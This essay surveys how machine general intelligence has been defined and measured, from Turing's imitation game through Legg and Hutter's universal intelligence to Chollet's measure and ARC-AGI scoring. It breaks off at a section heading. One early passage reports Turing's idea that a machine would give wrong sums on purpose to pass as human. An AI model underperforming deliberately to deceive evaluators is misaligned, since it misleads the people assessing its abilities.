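# Human-like generality in AI: what it would mean for a machine to understand and learn across diverse domains

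## What people mean by a machine with human-like generality

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual name for a machine with about as wide a range of abilities as a person. A person can use the same brain to cook, argue about politics, learn a card game from a friend and find the way home from an unfamiliar station, whereas most machines do one job. Computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers have asked since the first digital computers whether a machine could have such a range. Much of their disagreement is about definitions: how wide the range has to be, how well the machine has to perform, how quickly it has to learn, and whether it has to understand what it is doing or know anything about itself.

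### From the imitation game to AGI

The mathematician Alan Turing thought that arguing over the ordinary meaning of "think" would lead nowhere, so in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) he proposed the imitation game instead. A man and a woman sit out of sight and exchange typed messages with an interrogator, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's part, and the question becomes whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of a right identification after five minutes of questions. People sometimes mistake the 70 per cent in this forecast for the test's pass mark.

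The game tests breadth because the questions can come from almost any field. Turing's own samples include a request for a sonnet, a chess position and a sum, 34957 plus 70764. The witness pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. Turing later explains that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose, since perfect arithmetic would give it away. Imitating people can therefore help a machine in the game even when it makes the machine worse at the task. Turing also saw the opposite problem, that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this objection "a very strong one" and answered only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play well. A machine that plays badly might therefore be unintelligent, or it might only be unlike us.

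Turing's paper also describes universality, a property of digital computers that is easy to confuse with general intelligence. A single computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any machine that moves by distinct steps, but it needs a new program for each one. In 1950 people wrote those programs, so the computer's versatility came largely from its programmers.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, defined AI more practically in 1968 as the science of getting machines to do tasks "that would require intelligence if done by humans". François Chollet, who quotes this definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), connects it with a habit of judging machines one task at a time. Researchers of that period widely expected to achieve AI by encoding human skills as formal rules and storing human knowledge in databases, and until the mid-1980s AI textbooks often did not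 mention learning. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, add that Minsky's wording leaves open what intelligence is. The definition also doesn't require generality. A pocket calculator satisfies it, because long division takes intelligence in a person, but even a thousand separate successes of this sort would not tell anyone how the machine would do on the next task.

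The phrase "artificial general intelligence" goes back at least to Mark Gubrud in 1997. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects definitions of the term, including Gubrud's: systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can serve in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Other entries set quite different conditions. One ties human-level AI to automating most paid tasks, and another requires a "strong" AI to be conscious.

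Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007) gave the name to a research programme a decade after Gubrud used it. They contrasted AGI with "narrow AI", meaning programs for single jobs such as chess or medical diagnosis. By AGI they meant, loosely, systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve varied complex problems in varied contexts and learn to solve problems their makers did not foresee. A computer can be universal without having this last ability. The requirement of self-understanding is more surprising, and not all later definitions include it. In *Introduction*, which opens a later volume on the foundations of AGI, Wang and Goertzel give a rough definition that keeps the general-purpose ability and the extension to fundamentally new areas but does not mention self-understanding.

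Goertzel and Pennachin's definition does not mention human beings. They preferred "AGI" to "human-level intelligence" because people are very good at some tasks and poor at others, which makes a single human level hard to define, especially for a system not modeled on the brain. They also wrote that human intelligence is "not all that general". For example, most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but much better when the same problem is framed as a familiar social situation.

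### Broad, human-level and human-like

Usage has since drifted back towards comparison with humans, and the phrase "human-like general intelligence" now combines three distinct claims. The first is that a system is broad, meaning it can handle, or learn to handle, many different kinds of problem. The second is that it reaches human level, meaning it performs as well as a stated person or group on stated tasks under stated conditions. The third is that it is human-like in the strict sense, meaning it reaches its results in something like the way people do.

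A machine can outperform people at a task without being general. A classic chess engine looks ahead through possible sequences of moves, scores each position it reaches, and works backwards on the assumption that each side will choose its best move. The strongest engines beat every human player by examining vastly more positions than a person could, but they are useless for anything except chess. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), uses a simpler example, the pocket calculator, to show that level of ability and generality are independent dimensions, since calculators are superhuman but narrow.

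An octopus can hunt, hide, find its way through a maze and learn to open a jar, so it has a modest breadth that no chess engine has. But it falls far below people on nearly any test people would think to set, and much of its nervous system lies in its arms, so nobody would expect it to work as we do. Such breadth comes in degrees. *Essentials of general intelligence*, Peter Voss's chapter in Goertzel and Pennachin's book, describes a continuum from genetically fixed responses, through the flexibility of an animal such as a dog, to human learning.

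Early language models are a more disputed example of systems that are general but below human level. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues, in Musser's article, that they were already general although barely articulate, because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. He also accepts that language plays a different role in the models than in people. People who lose the ability to speak or understand words through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music, whereas the models have no clean separation between language and reasoning. This is decent evidence that models and people are organised differently, but it does not settle whether they solve a given problem differently.

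Likeness can also occur without the other two. Psychologists use the ACT-R framework to simulate human thinking, and Goertzel and Pennachin rate it an excellent tool for modelling how people perform on fairly narrow and simple tasks. A good simulation of a seven-year-old learning to subtract would reproduce the child's wrong answers, so it would be human-like but worse at subtraction than a basic calculator.

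When people confuse a machine's level with its generality, a failure on one can pass for a success on the other. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) objects to treating "AGI" and "human-level AI" as the same thing. It imagines a company that announces its creation and invites the public to try it. When a tester asks about tasks the AI cannot do, its creators answer that it is human-level, and that most people cannot do those tasks either. This may be a fair defence of the machine's level, but it gives up any claim to a generality wider than ours. In a passage quoted in the same paper, Chollet uses "generality" for the range of problems relevant to people, which he admits is general only in a limited sense. He keeps "universality" for a range that would include any task that could practically be tackled in our universe. On that usage, human generality is a reference range, and which humans supply the level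 is a further choice.

Goertzel and Pennachin wrote that intelligence is about "what, not how", though they allowed that some internal structures might turn out to be necessary in any sufficiently intelligent system. The method still matters in practice because nobody can test every case, and evidence about how a system works helps predict what it will do in new ones. For example, a pupil who has learned to carry digits and one who has memorised last year's answers will get the same mark on last year's paper, but only the first will get new sums right. A reliable method need not be a human one, though, since a calculator does arithmetic reliably without working the way people do.

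### Models, training, benchmarks and harnesses

Most of the present argument is about large language models. These are programs with adjustable values, often billions of them, that continue a text one word or fragment of a word at a time. To make one, a developer collects an enormous body of text, called the training data, and has the model guess each next word in it. After each guess, a training procedure shifts the values slightly to make the right word more likely. Musser points out that guessing well requires grammar and considerable knowledge of the world. Developers then refine the model in a stage called post-training. *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online article on an international review of AI safety, reports that improvements increasingly depend on this stage.

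A model's training distribution is the range of cases its training data came from, including how often each kind occurs. For a typical model, English prose and popular programming languages lie near the middle of it. A card game that a family invented last week lies outside, though a game with similar rules may well lie inside. Goertzel and Pennachin quote a textbook definition by which an automaton behaves intelligently if, after training, it takes the correct action on new data "within the same context". They thought the ordinary AI programs of their day met that standard but were still not general, because they worked only within that context. When a model's training data cover much of the internet, outsiders often find it hard to tell where the context ends.

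In the 1940s, the psychologist Raymond Cattell drew a related distinction between fluid and crystallised ability in people. Fluid ability is the capacity to solve unfamiliar problems, such as finding the rule behind a row of strange shapes. Crystallised ability is the use of acquired knowledge and skills, such as vocabulary or the method for solving a quadratic equation. Cyc, a project from the mid-1980s whose staff typed common-sense facts into a computer in logical notation, relied on something close to pure crystallised ability. The two are difficult to distinguish by observing a language model's behaviour, because a puzzle that requires fluid ability in a person may require little more than recall in a model if the training data contained something very similar.

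Researchers compare models by means of benchmarks, which are set collections of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A score can support two quite different conclusions. Dhar and colleagues distinguish a modest reading, on which the score shows how well a system performs over some range of tasks, from a realist one, on which it reveals a hidden property called intelligence that causes the good performance. They favour the modest reading and define generality accordingly. Give the system a mark between 0 and 1 on every task, and take the average, weighted by how likely each task is to come up:

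*generality of M = E*<sub>*t*∼*Q*</sub> *[f*<sub>*M*</sub>*(t)]*

Here *f*<sub>*M*</sub>*(t)* is the score of model *M* on task *t*, and *Q* is the distribution of tasks. Much depends on who chooses *Q*. To support their view, they show that models' scores on ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzle benchmarks that many people treat as tests of intelligence, poorly predict their standing on LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. This evidence seems weaker to me than they think, since voters may like an answer for its tone.

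The last term is the harness, which The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes as the software around a model that sets which tools it can reach, what it remembers between requests and how it manages its context (the text it has in view at a given moment). The harness can greatly change a model's score on ARC-AGI-3, the latest test in the ARC-AGI series, which puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, which built the test, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. With a harness that also preserved the model's reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, it scored 99.9% at a lower cost. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a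 similar result for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of one game, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's own harness.

A score measures a model and its harness together, and there is a case for each harness. The standard harness treats every model alike, which makes it suitable for comparing models. But a person playing the same game remembers their reasoning from one move to the next, so a harness that discards the model's reasoning after each move may understate what the model can do.

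The same test also shows the difference between matching human performance and solving problems the way people do. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, and it did so while turning the games into logical rules in a shorthand it devised. The action count measures how well it performed relative to people, but not whether people solve the games in a comparable way.

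These distinctions became pressing in September 2026, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he believed his company had reached AGI (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived. Neither named a test that the model had passed to qualify as AGI. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, noted that Huang's post left out the standard he had given in March, the ability to create a billion-dollar company.

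## Breadth: how many kinds of problem a system can handle

Any average over tasks depends on which tasks it includes. Under the formula that Dhar and colleagues propose, a chess engine is perfectly general if every task in *Q* is a chess problem, and hardly general at all if *Q* covers the jobs in a hospital. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready made well known in the 1990s, rule out the obvious remedy of counting every possible problem equally so that nobody's preferences affect the result.

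### No learner is best at everything

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) states that every learning algorithm has the same expected error when averaged uniformly over all possible problems of a given form. An algorithm that does better than average on some problems therefore does worse on others. Suppose, for example, that a hidden rule assigns yes or no to each of four cards, and a learner sees the answers for three cards and has to guess the fourth. Whatever the three answers are, exactly two of the 16 possible rules fit them, one with yes on the fourth card and the other with no. Any guess is right under one of these rules and wrong under the other. So a learner that looks for patterns, one that tosses a coin and one that always bets against the pattern all guess correctly 50 per cent of the time on average over the 16 rules.

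In practice, some learners do much better than others because the problems people face are not drawn uniformly from all possible problems. With 40 yes-or-no inputs, a rule is a table of about 1.1 trillion answers, and nearly all such tables have no pattern that would allow a much shorter description. Real problems tend to have regularities, and a learner that expects the right ones will find them sooner. One learner can therefore be more general than another only relative to a range of problems and a judgment about how much each problem counts.

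Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, restate the theorem in terms of energy. If a system spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, the amount for each task approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will beat it. This is a separate argument, because the theorem holds even for a learner with unlimited energy, whereas the energy argument is strong only if the tasks have little in common. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share an underlying structure.

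### Universal intelligence

The best-known attempt to cover every problem while giving some more weight than others is *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter. They reviewed psychologists' definitions of intelligence, condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then defined each part of that phrase precisely.

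An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, someone repeatedly tosses two 50-cent coins while the agent guesses how many heads will come up, winning a dollar for a right guess and nothing for a wrong one. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are heavily biased, an agent that keeps count will notice and change its guess. The score of an agent over all such environments is

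*Υ(π) = Σ*<sub>*μ*∈*E*</sub> *2*<sup>−*K(μ)*</sup> *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup>

- *π* is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- *μ* is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
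- *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup> is the total reward that agent *π* can expect in environment *μ*, a number between 0 and 1.
- *K(μ)* is the length in bits of the shortest program for *μ* on some chosen computer, called the reference machine.
- *Σ* means that we add up the results for all the environments, and *Υ* (upsilon) is the agent's score.

Capping the total reward each environment can give settles how to compare quick success with slow success. Legg and Hutter imagine one agent that soon earns 0.9 in every round, and another that earns 0.2 per round for 80 rounds while it explores and then 1.0 per round forever. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 it trails by about 900 to 936. With a cap, the way each environment spreads its limited reward over time determines how much an agent gains from patience.

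The weights, 2<sup>−*K(μ)*</sup>, are needed because an infinite set of environments cannot be weighted equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but 58 would be counted as wrong on an intelligence test.

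An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 2<sup>−10</sup>, or 1/1,024. For a 20-bit environment, the weight is 1/1,048,576. An agent that earns nothing in the 10-bit environment would therefore need perfect results in 1,024 environments of 20 bits to make up the loss. Program length does not measure difficulty, because an environment with an intricate structure, and so a long program, can still give full reward whatever the agent does.

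The definition is exact and does not mention human beings, so no one has to decide which human to copy. However, *K* cannot be computed in general. Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a computer can only approach the true score in the limit, which makes a practical test hard to build.

The weights are also open to question. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weighting. This objection has some merit, because Occam's razor is advice about which explanation to believe, and the formula turns it into a rule about which tasks matter. Legg and Hutter argue that a good test should, on average, reward agents for using the razor correctly. But an environment that takes 1,000 bits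 to describe, very little for anything resembling an office or a kitchen, has a weight of about 1 in 10<sup>301</sup>.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the machine that runs it. A chess environment might take a few bits on a machine with a built-in command for chess and thousands of bits on another. For some purposes this hardly matters, because one machine can run another's programs through a translator of fixed length. Changing the machine therefore alters *K* by no more than a constant, and a program that uses these weights to predict a sequence will make only a limited number of extra mistakes.

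Intelligence scores have no such protection, as Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They start from AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on a given reference machine. They then describe an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward for ever, while any other first action leads to full reward for ever, and pick a new reference machine that gives this one environment, say, 99.9 per cent of the total weight. On the new machine, the same agent scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts with any other action scores at least 0.999.

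They also prove that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. This time the dominant environment works normally as long as an agent follows the favoured behaviour, but gives no further reward once the agent deviates.

Leike and Hutter accept that these rigged machines are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of "natural" with which to exclude them. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to find a stable ranking of machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that none exists. Another proposal is to admit only machines that can simulate, and be simulated by, some ordinary machine with a short translator. Someone still has to choose the ordinary machine, and the restriction may exclude few rigged machines. Leike and Hutter calculate that if a machine is rigged to hold an agent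 to a fixed behaviour whenever that behaviour promises more than a thousandth of the maximum reward, it can run ordinary programs with a translator of only 10 bits. The translator in the other direction is longer for more complicated behaviours, but short for a simple one such as doing nothing.

Comparing agents over all computable environments requires weighting the environments. Without weights, one agent would count as better than another only if it did at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent is better than any other in this sense, because for every agent there are environments that reward it and penalize its rivals. Changing the weights can reverse a ranking, but people who agree on a reference machine will still agree on the ranking, so the measure remains usable as a relative one.

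### Success plotted against difficulty

Of two systems with the same average score, one might miss only the hardest tasks while the other misses easy and hard ones alike. In 2021 José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a way to separate a system's capability from its generality. As Dhar and colleagues describe it, an evaluator grades each task by difficulty, which rises with the resources needed to solve it, and plots the system's average success at each grade. Capability is the area under this curve, and generality is one divided by the spread of the system's successes along the difficulty scale. On this view, a general system solves nearly every task up to a certain difficulty and few beyond it, whereas a specialist solves some very hard tasks but fails many easy ones.

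For example, suppose two systems are tested on tasks whose difficulty ranges from 0 to 10. System A solves every task below 5 and none above, and system B solves half the tasks at every difficulty. Both have an area of 5 under the curve of success rate against difficulty, so they are equally capable. Dhar and colleagues' formula for the spread gives about 3.2 for A and 6.5 for B, which makes A about twice as general.

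Their formula also rates a third system, which solves everything below difficulty 2 and nothing above, as about four times as general as A because its spread is only 0.8, even though A can do everything that system can and more. At least in this form, the measure does not separate generality from capability.

Dhar and colleagues also argue that sorting tasks by difficulty keeps the result stable when the mix of tasks changes. This seems too strong, because each point on the curve is an average over all the tasks of that difficulty. If an evaluator replaces half of a set of chess problems with equally difficult cooking problems, a chess engine's curve will drop by half.

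A coarser approach sorts systems into grades. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel's 2025 framework for AI agents treats generality as one of four graded dimensions, alongside autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity. DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" similarly separates breadth from performance. Grades are easier to apply than a curve, but they depend on how one counts kinds of task. For example, translation from French and translation from Korean might count as one kind or two.

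### Whether people are general

Many definitions avoid these difficulties by taking the range of tasks from human beings. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, objected in December 2025 that this range is not general either. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes his case from a podcast, and he and his co-authors develop it in the paper by Goldfeder and colleagues. It comes to roughly this:

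1. A general intelligence would be able to do, or at least learn to do, any task whatever.
2. Evolution fitted people to the tasks that mattered for their survival, and they do badly at most others.
3. People overlook this because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.
4. So human intelligence is specialised, and its generality is an illusion.
5. "General intelligence" is in practice a name for human-level intelligence.
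6. So the name does not describe anything general.

LeCun's favourite evidence for the second premise is chess. People have too little memory to search through many sequences of moves, so a modern computer easily beats them. Goldfeder and colleagues add that Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, is good at chess only compared with other people. But how well he plays is a separate question from how many kinds of problem people can handle. Carlsen learned a game that did not exist when the human brain evolved, which counts in favour of human breadth even if he plays it badly by a computer's standards.

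Goldfeder and colleagues have a better argument, based on numbers. They argue that a person has finite memory, time and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. This is true of every physical system, and most of the excluded problems are patternless tables like the ones described earlier. If generality required handling those, nothing could have it. The argument therefore depends on the first premise, that a general system must handle every possible problem, which few people who use the word "general" would accept.

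Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, rejected that premise in posts quoted by The Decoder, accusing LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree around the problems it is learning. But he argued that, in theory, a general system's architecture can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described brains and large AI models as approximately Turing machines, which are idealised computers. He found it remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

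The appeal to Turing machines is the weaker half of this reply. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that brains are even approximately universal in Turing's sense, and answer that even if they are, the important question is how much they can do with the resources they have. Universality is also too weak a standard for generality, since the computers of 1950 already met it and still needed people to write their programs.

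The argument from invention is much stronger, because it concerns what people have learned to do. If the range of tasks that evolution equipped people for includes calculus and aircraft design, it is not very narrow. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* wrote that people can learn "anything not everything". For example, a student can become a surgeon, a pianist or a tax lawyer, but is unlikely to become all three.

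Much of the dispute over AGI is about the term itself. LeCun accepts that machines will eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent. But in a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called AGI "kind of a misnomer" and offered "advanced machine intelligence" instead. In February 2026, Hassabis defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have, which does not require universality, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial Generative Intelligence may be on horizon in 5-10 years*.

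Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with a new goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system has it if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and also to do useful tasks they cannot. They measure it by how fast the system learns new skills, and say their proposal is closest to Chollet's definition of intelligence. They expect specialists to do best, and their main example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. They doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry would predict protein shapes as well, unless it contained something like a specialist for each job. But a system that contains many specialists and picks the right one for each task is still broad as a whole.

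The proposal usefully replaces a fixed list of skills with learning, but it still requires choosing tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues do not define "useful", and a system may learn languages quickly and motor skills slowly, so its overall speed depends on how much each counts. They also dismiss Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible because no finite system could do well in every computable environment. That would be a good objection to a pass mark, but Legg and Hutter offer a scale, which can be useful even if no system reaches the top.

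### Defining generality without a task distribution

Majumdar argues that a claim that some system is AGI has no definite meaning until someone specifies a set of tasks, a distribution over them, a scoring method and a resource budget. Majumdar's definition combines nine conditions. The one for breadth requires the system to reach a threshold score with probability at least 1 − *δ* on a task drawn at random from the distribution, where *δ* is the failure rate the evaluator will tolerate.

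The theorems behind this conclusion prove less than Majumdar claims. To show that generality varies with the distribution of tasks, Majumdar picks one task that a system does well and one that it does badly, then compares a distribution containing only the first with one containing only the second. The system counts as general under the first distribution but not the second, but nobody would use a single task to test generality. The proof does not show that the result would change between two reasonably varied distributions.

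A second theorem is supposed to show that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can destroy a system's generality, but the proof only works for changes larger than *δ*, the share of failures the evaluator tolerates. Suppose an evaluator tolerates failure on 5 per cent of tasks and the system fails on 0.1 per cent. Moving 1 per cent of the probability onto tasks that it fails raises its failure rate to about 1.1 per cent at most, so it still passes. The proof of a related theorem on robustness has an error in its last step, which requires 1 to be no greater than 1 − *δ*. This is false unless the evaluator tolerates no failures.

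Another of Majumdar's theorems points to a definition that needs no distribution over tasks. For a finite list of tasks, the lowest average a system can get under any distribution equals its score on its worst task. So a system that scores at least 0.8 on every task averages at least 0.8 however anyone weights them. Majumdar grants that such worst-case definitions are well-defined, but sets them aside because they are usually unattainable for rich sets of tasks, and because adding one very hard task can drastically lower a system's score.

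A definition of generality can therefore do without a distribution, but it still needs a stated range of tasks and a standard of success. Majumdar's dismissal of AGI forecasts as "category errors" is thus too sweeping, since a forecast that specifies both is meaningful. But by the worst-case standard, no individual person is general, because nobody is good at everything on a long list of things that people do. A definition that counts an ordinary person as general has to allow some failures and specify how much each one counts.

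## Learning new skills quickly and keeping them

Most people cannot fly a plane, read a balance sheet or speak Finnish, but nearly everyone could learn at least one of these. A score for what people can do today doesn't measure their ability to learn. Such a score is even less informative for machines, because a machine can have a skill it never had to learn. To measure learning, a tester has to find out how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of help, and whether it still has the skill a month later.

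### Skill that a developer can buy

In a person, skill is good evidence of an ability to learn. Nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have learned it, and can probably learn other things too. Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that this inference fails for machines, because a developer can make a machine skilled at one task without making it good at learning others. The developer can build the knowledge in, as the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue did, or supply unlimited training data.

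Chollet's example of gaining skill through data is a table that stores every situation it has met, along with a suitable response, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar stored one. With enough examples, such a table could master any video game. But it would handle novelty no better after a billion examples than after a thousand, because its rule for judging similarity never changes. Chollet accepts this approach when skill is the only goal, but objects to treating the resulting skill as a sign of intelligence, which he defines as how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

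In words, his measure is the skill a system gains, weighted by how far the task requires it to go beyond its training, and divided by what it knew beforehand plus what the training told it. In simplified symbols:

*I = average over tasks of [ w · S · GD / (P + E) ]*

- *S* is the level of skill the system reaches on a task.
- *w* is the value that the evaluator places on that skill.
- *GD* is generalisation difficulty, a number between 0 and 1. It is the share of a good solution that the system cannot get from its starting state and the simplest rule that fits its training.
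- *P* stands for priors, the share of the solution already present in the system before training.
- *E* is experience, the information about the solution that training supplies.

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if the number is above zero", but the next point, −0.1, is also labelled "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one would have got this right. A task has high generalisation difficulty when the shortest rule that fits past examples needs a lot of rewriting to work on future ones.

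Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 0.8 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5 and a value of 1. If the first has priors of 0.1 and needs experience of 0.1, it scores 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.2, or 2. If the second has the same priors but needs experience of 0.7, it scores 0.5. Built-in knowledge lowers a system's score even more. A system that starts with 0.7 of the solution can face a generalisation difficulty of at most 0.3, because only 0.3 of the solution is missing. With the same skill and experience of 0.1, it scores no more than 0.3.

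The formula defines these quantities by the length of the shortest program, which nobody can compute in general, a problem it shares with Legg and Hutter's measure. It also leaves out computing time and energy, which Chollet treats as separate kinds of efficiency. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but questions whether intelligence is only that. This doubt seems right, because an elderly judge who learns new skills slowly but reasons superbly from a lifetime of cases would score poorly on the formula, yet few people would call her unintelligent.

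### Puzzles and games that need little prior knowledge

Chollet could not measure priors directly, so he tried to design a test that makes them equal for all test-takers. It assumes only what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, which people have from birth or soon after: an understanding that objects persist and collide and that some things pursue goals, along with the basics of number and geometry. The puzzles avoid words, arrows and anything else people have to be taught.

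In the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, a test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids. They must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with the colour of its border. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers are of little use. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but combines several steps or rules. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people spend an average of about 30 seconds on an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds on an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

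The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of a hidden set of version 1 puzzles with a program that tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024 the best entry had reached 53.5%, using a method that keeps training a model during the test. OpenAI's o1 and o3, models that reason at length before answering, then made rapid progress on version 1. But the released o3 scored only 3% on version 2, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, while a typical person scores about 60%. The winning entry in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) scored 24% on version 2 at 20 cents a puzzle.

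This scheme is hard to apply to large language models. Under Chollet's guidelines, a test like this should not be used on AI systems with more built-in knowledge than it assumes. A model trained on much of the internet very probably has more, and the foundation suspects that leading models have also trained on many near-copies of the puzzles. A high score shows that a system can solve the puzzles from a few examples, but Chollet's formula also requires an estimate of the system's prior knowledge and training, which the score does not include.

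ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the aim, so the player has to experiment, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to achieve it. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers count two games as too similar if one program could play both and still be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined.

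### Scoring by the number of moves

The score for a level compares the number of actions a machine takes with a human baseline:

*level score = (human actions / machine actions)*<sup>*2*</sup>

If the baseline is 10 actions, a machine that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Because of the squaring, slow, blind search earns almost nothing. A score of 1% is impossible on the official leaderboard, however, because ARC Prize saves money by stopping a machine after five times the human median for the level. A machine that needed 100 actions would have to stop at 50 and would score zero, so a finished level earns at least 4%.

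Later levels count more toward the score. In a five-level game, the first level is worth 1/15 of the total and the last is worth 5/15, so a machine that matches human speed on the first three levels and finishes no others gets 6/15, or 40%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a machine can reason for any length of time between moves without losing points.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported in March that the benchmark's human baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, and that no level could score more than 100%. On 14 April, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced that the baseline would instead be the median player on each level, and that the cap would rise to 115%. One lucky early choice could make the second-best run nearly impossible to match, and the old cap meant that a player who easily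 beat the baseline on every level but one still finished below 100%. The new rules raised scores by about half a percentage point.

The April paper specifies the upper median, meaning the third-best of four or five people who finished the level. It is less clear about the cap on a level's score. The text gives 115%, but the formula limits the ratio to 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow about 132%. The discrepancy matters little in practice, because a game's total cannot exceed the weighted share of its levels that the machine completes.

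### What people score

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it. This doesn't mean that a typical person can finish them all. In ARC Prize's figures for the 25 public games, people completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished one game, but only two of 14 finished another. Because the baseline for each level leaves out everyone who failed it, a typical person would score well below 100%.

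*momom2's shortform* likens presenting scores of 100% for humans and under 1% for AI side by side to p-hacking, the practice of adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. The criticism is partly fair, since the human score counts games that at least two people could finish, while the AI score measures efficiency. But models that finish hardly any levels would do badly on almost any scale.

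OpenAI estimated, in one sentence of its July post about harness settings, that the average human tester scored 48%. The post cites official gameplay logs but doesn't show the calculation. ARC Prize had released full logs only for the public games, so the estimate probably describes those, which are easier than the private ones. The testers were paid about $130 a session to come to a test centre in San Francisco, and they may differ from the average person. The figure is plausible because players keep some credit if they stop early and lose some if they finish slowly. Using the paper's graphs and help from Claude, momom2 estimated that the human average was between 40% and 80%.

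The earlier versions show a similar gap between what some humans can solve and what most humans do solve. For *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), ARC Prize tested 407 people and kept puzzles that at least two of them could solve within two attempts. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* describes an independent study of version 1 in which 1,729 people recruited online averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles, although nearly every puzzle was solved by at least one person.

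### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

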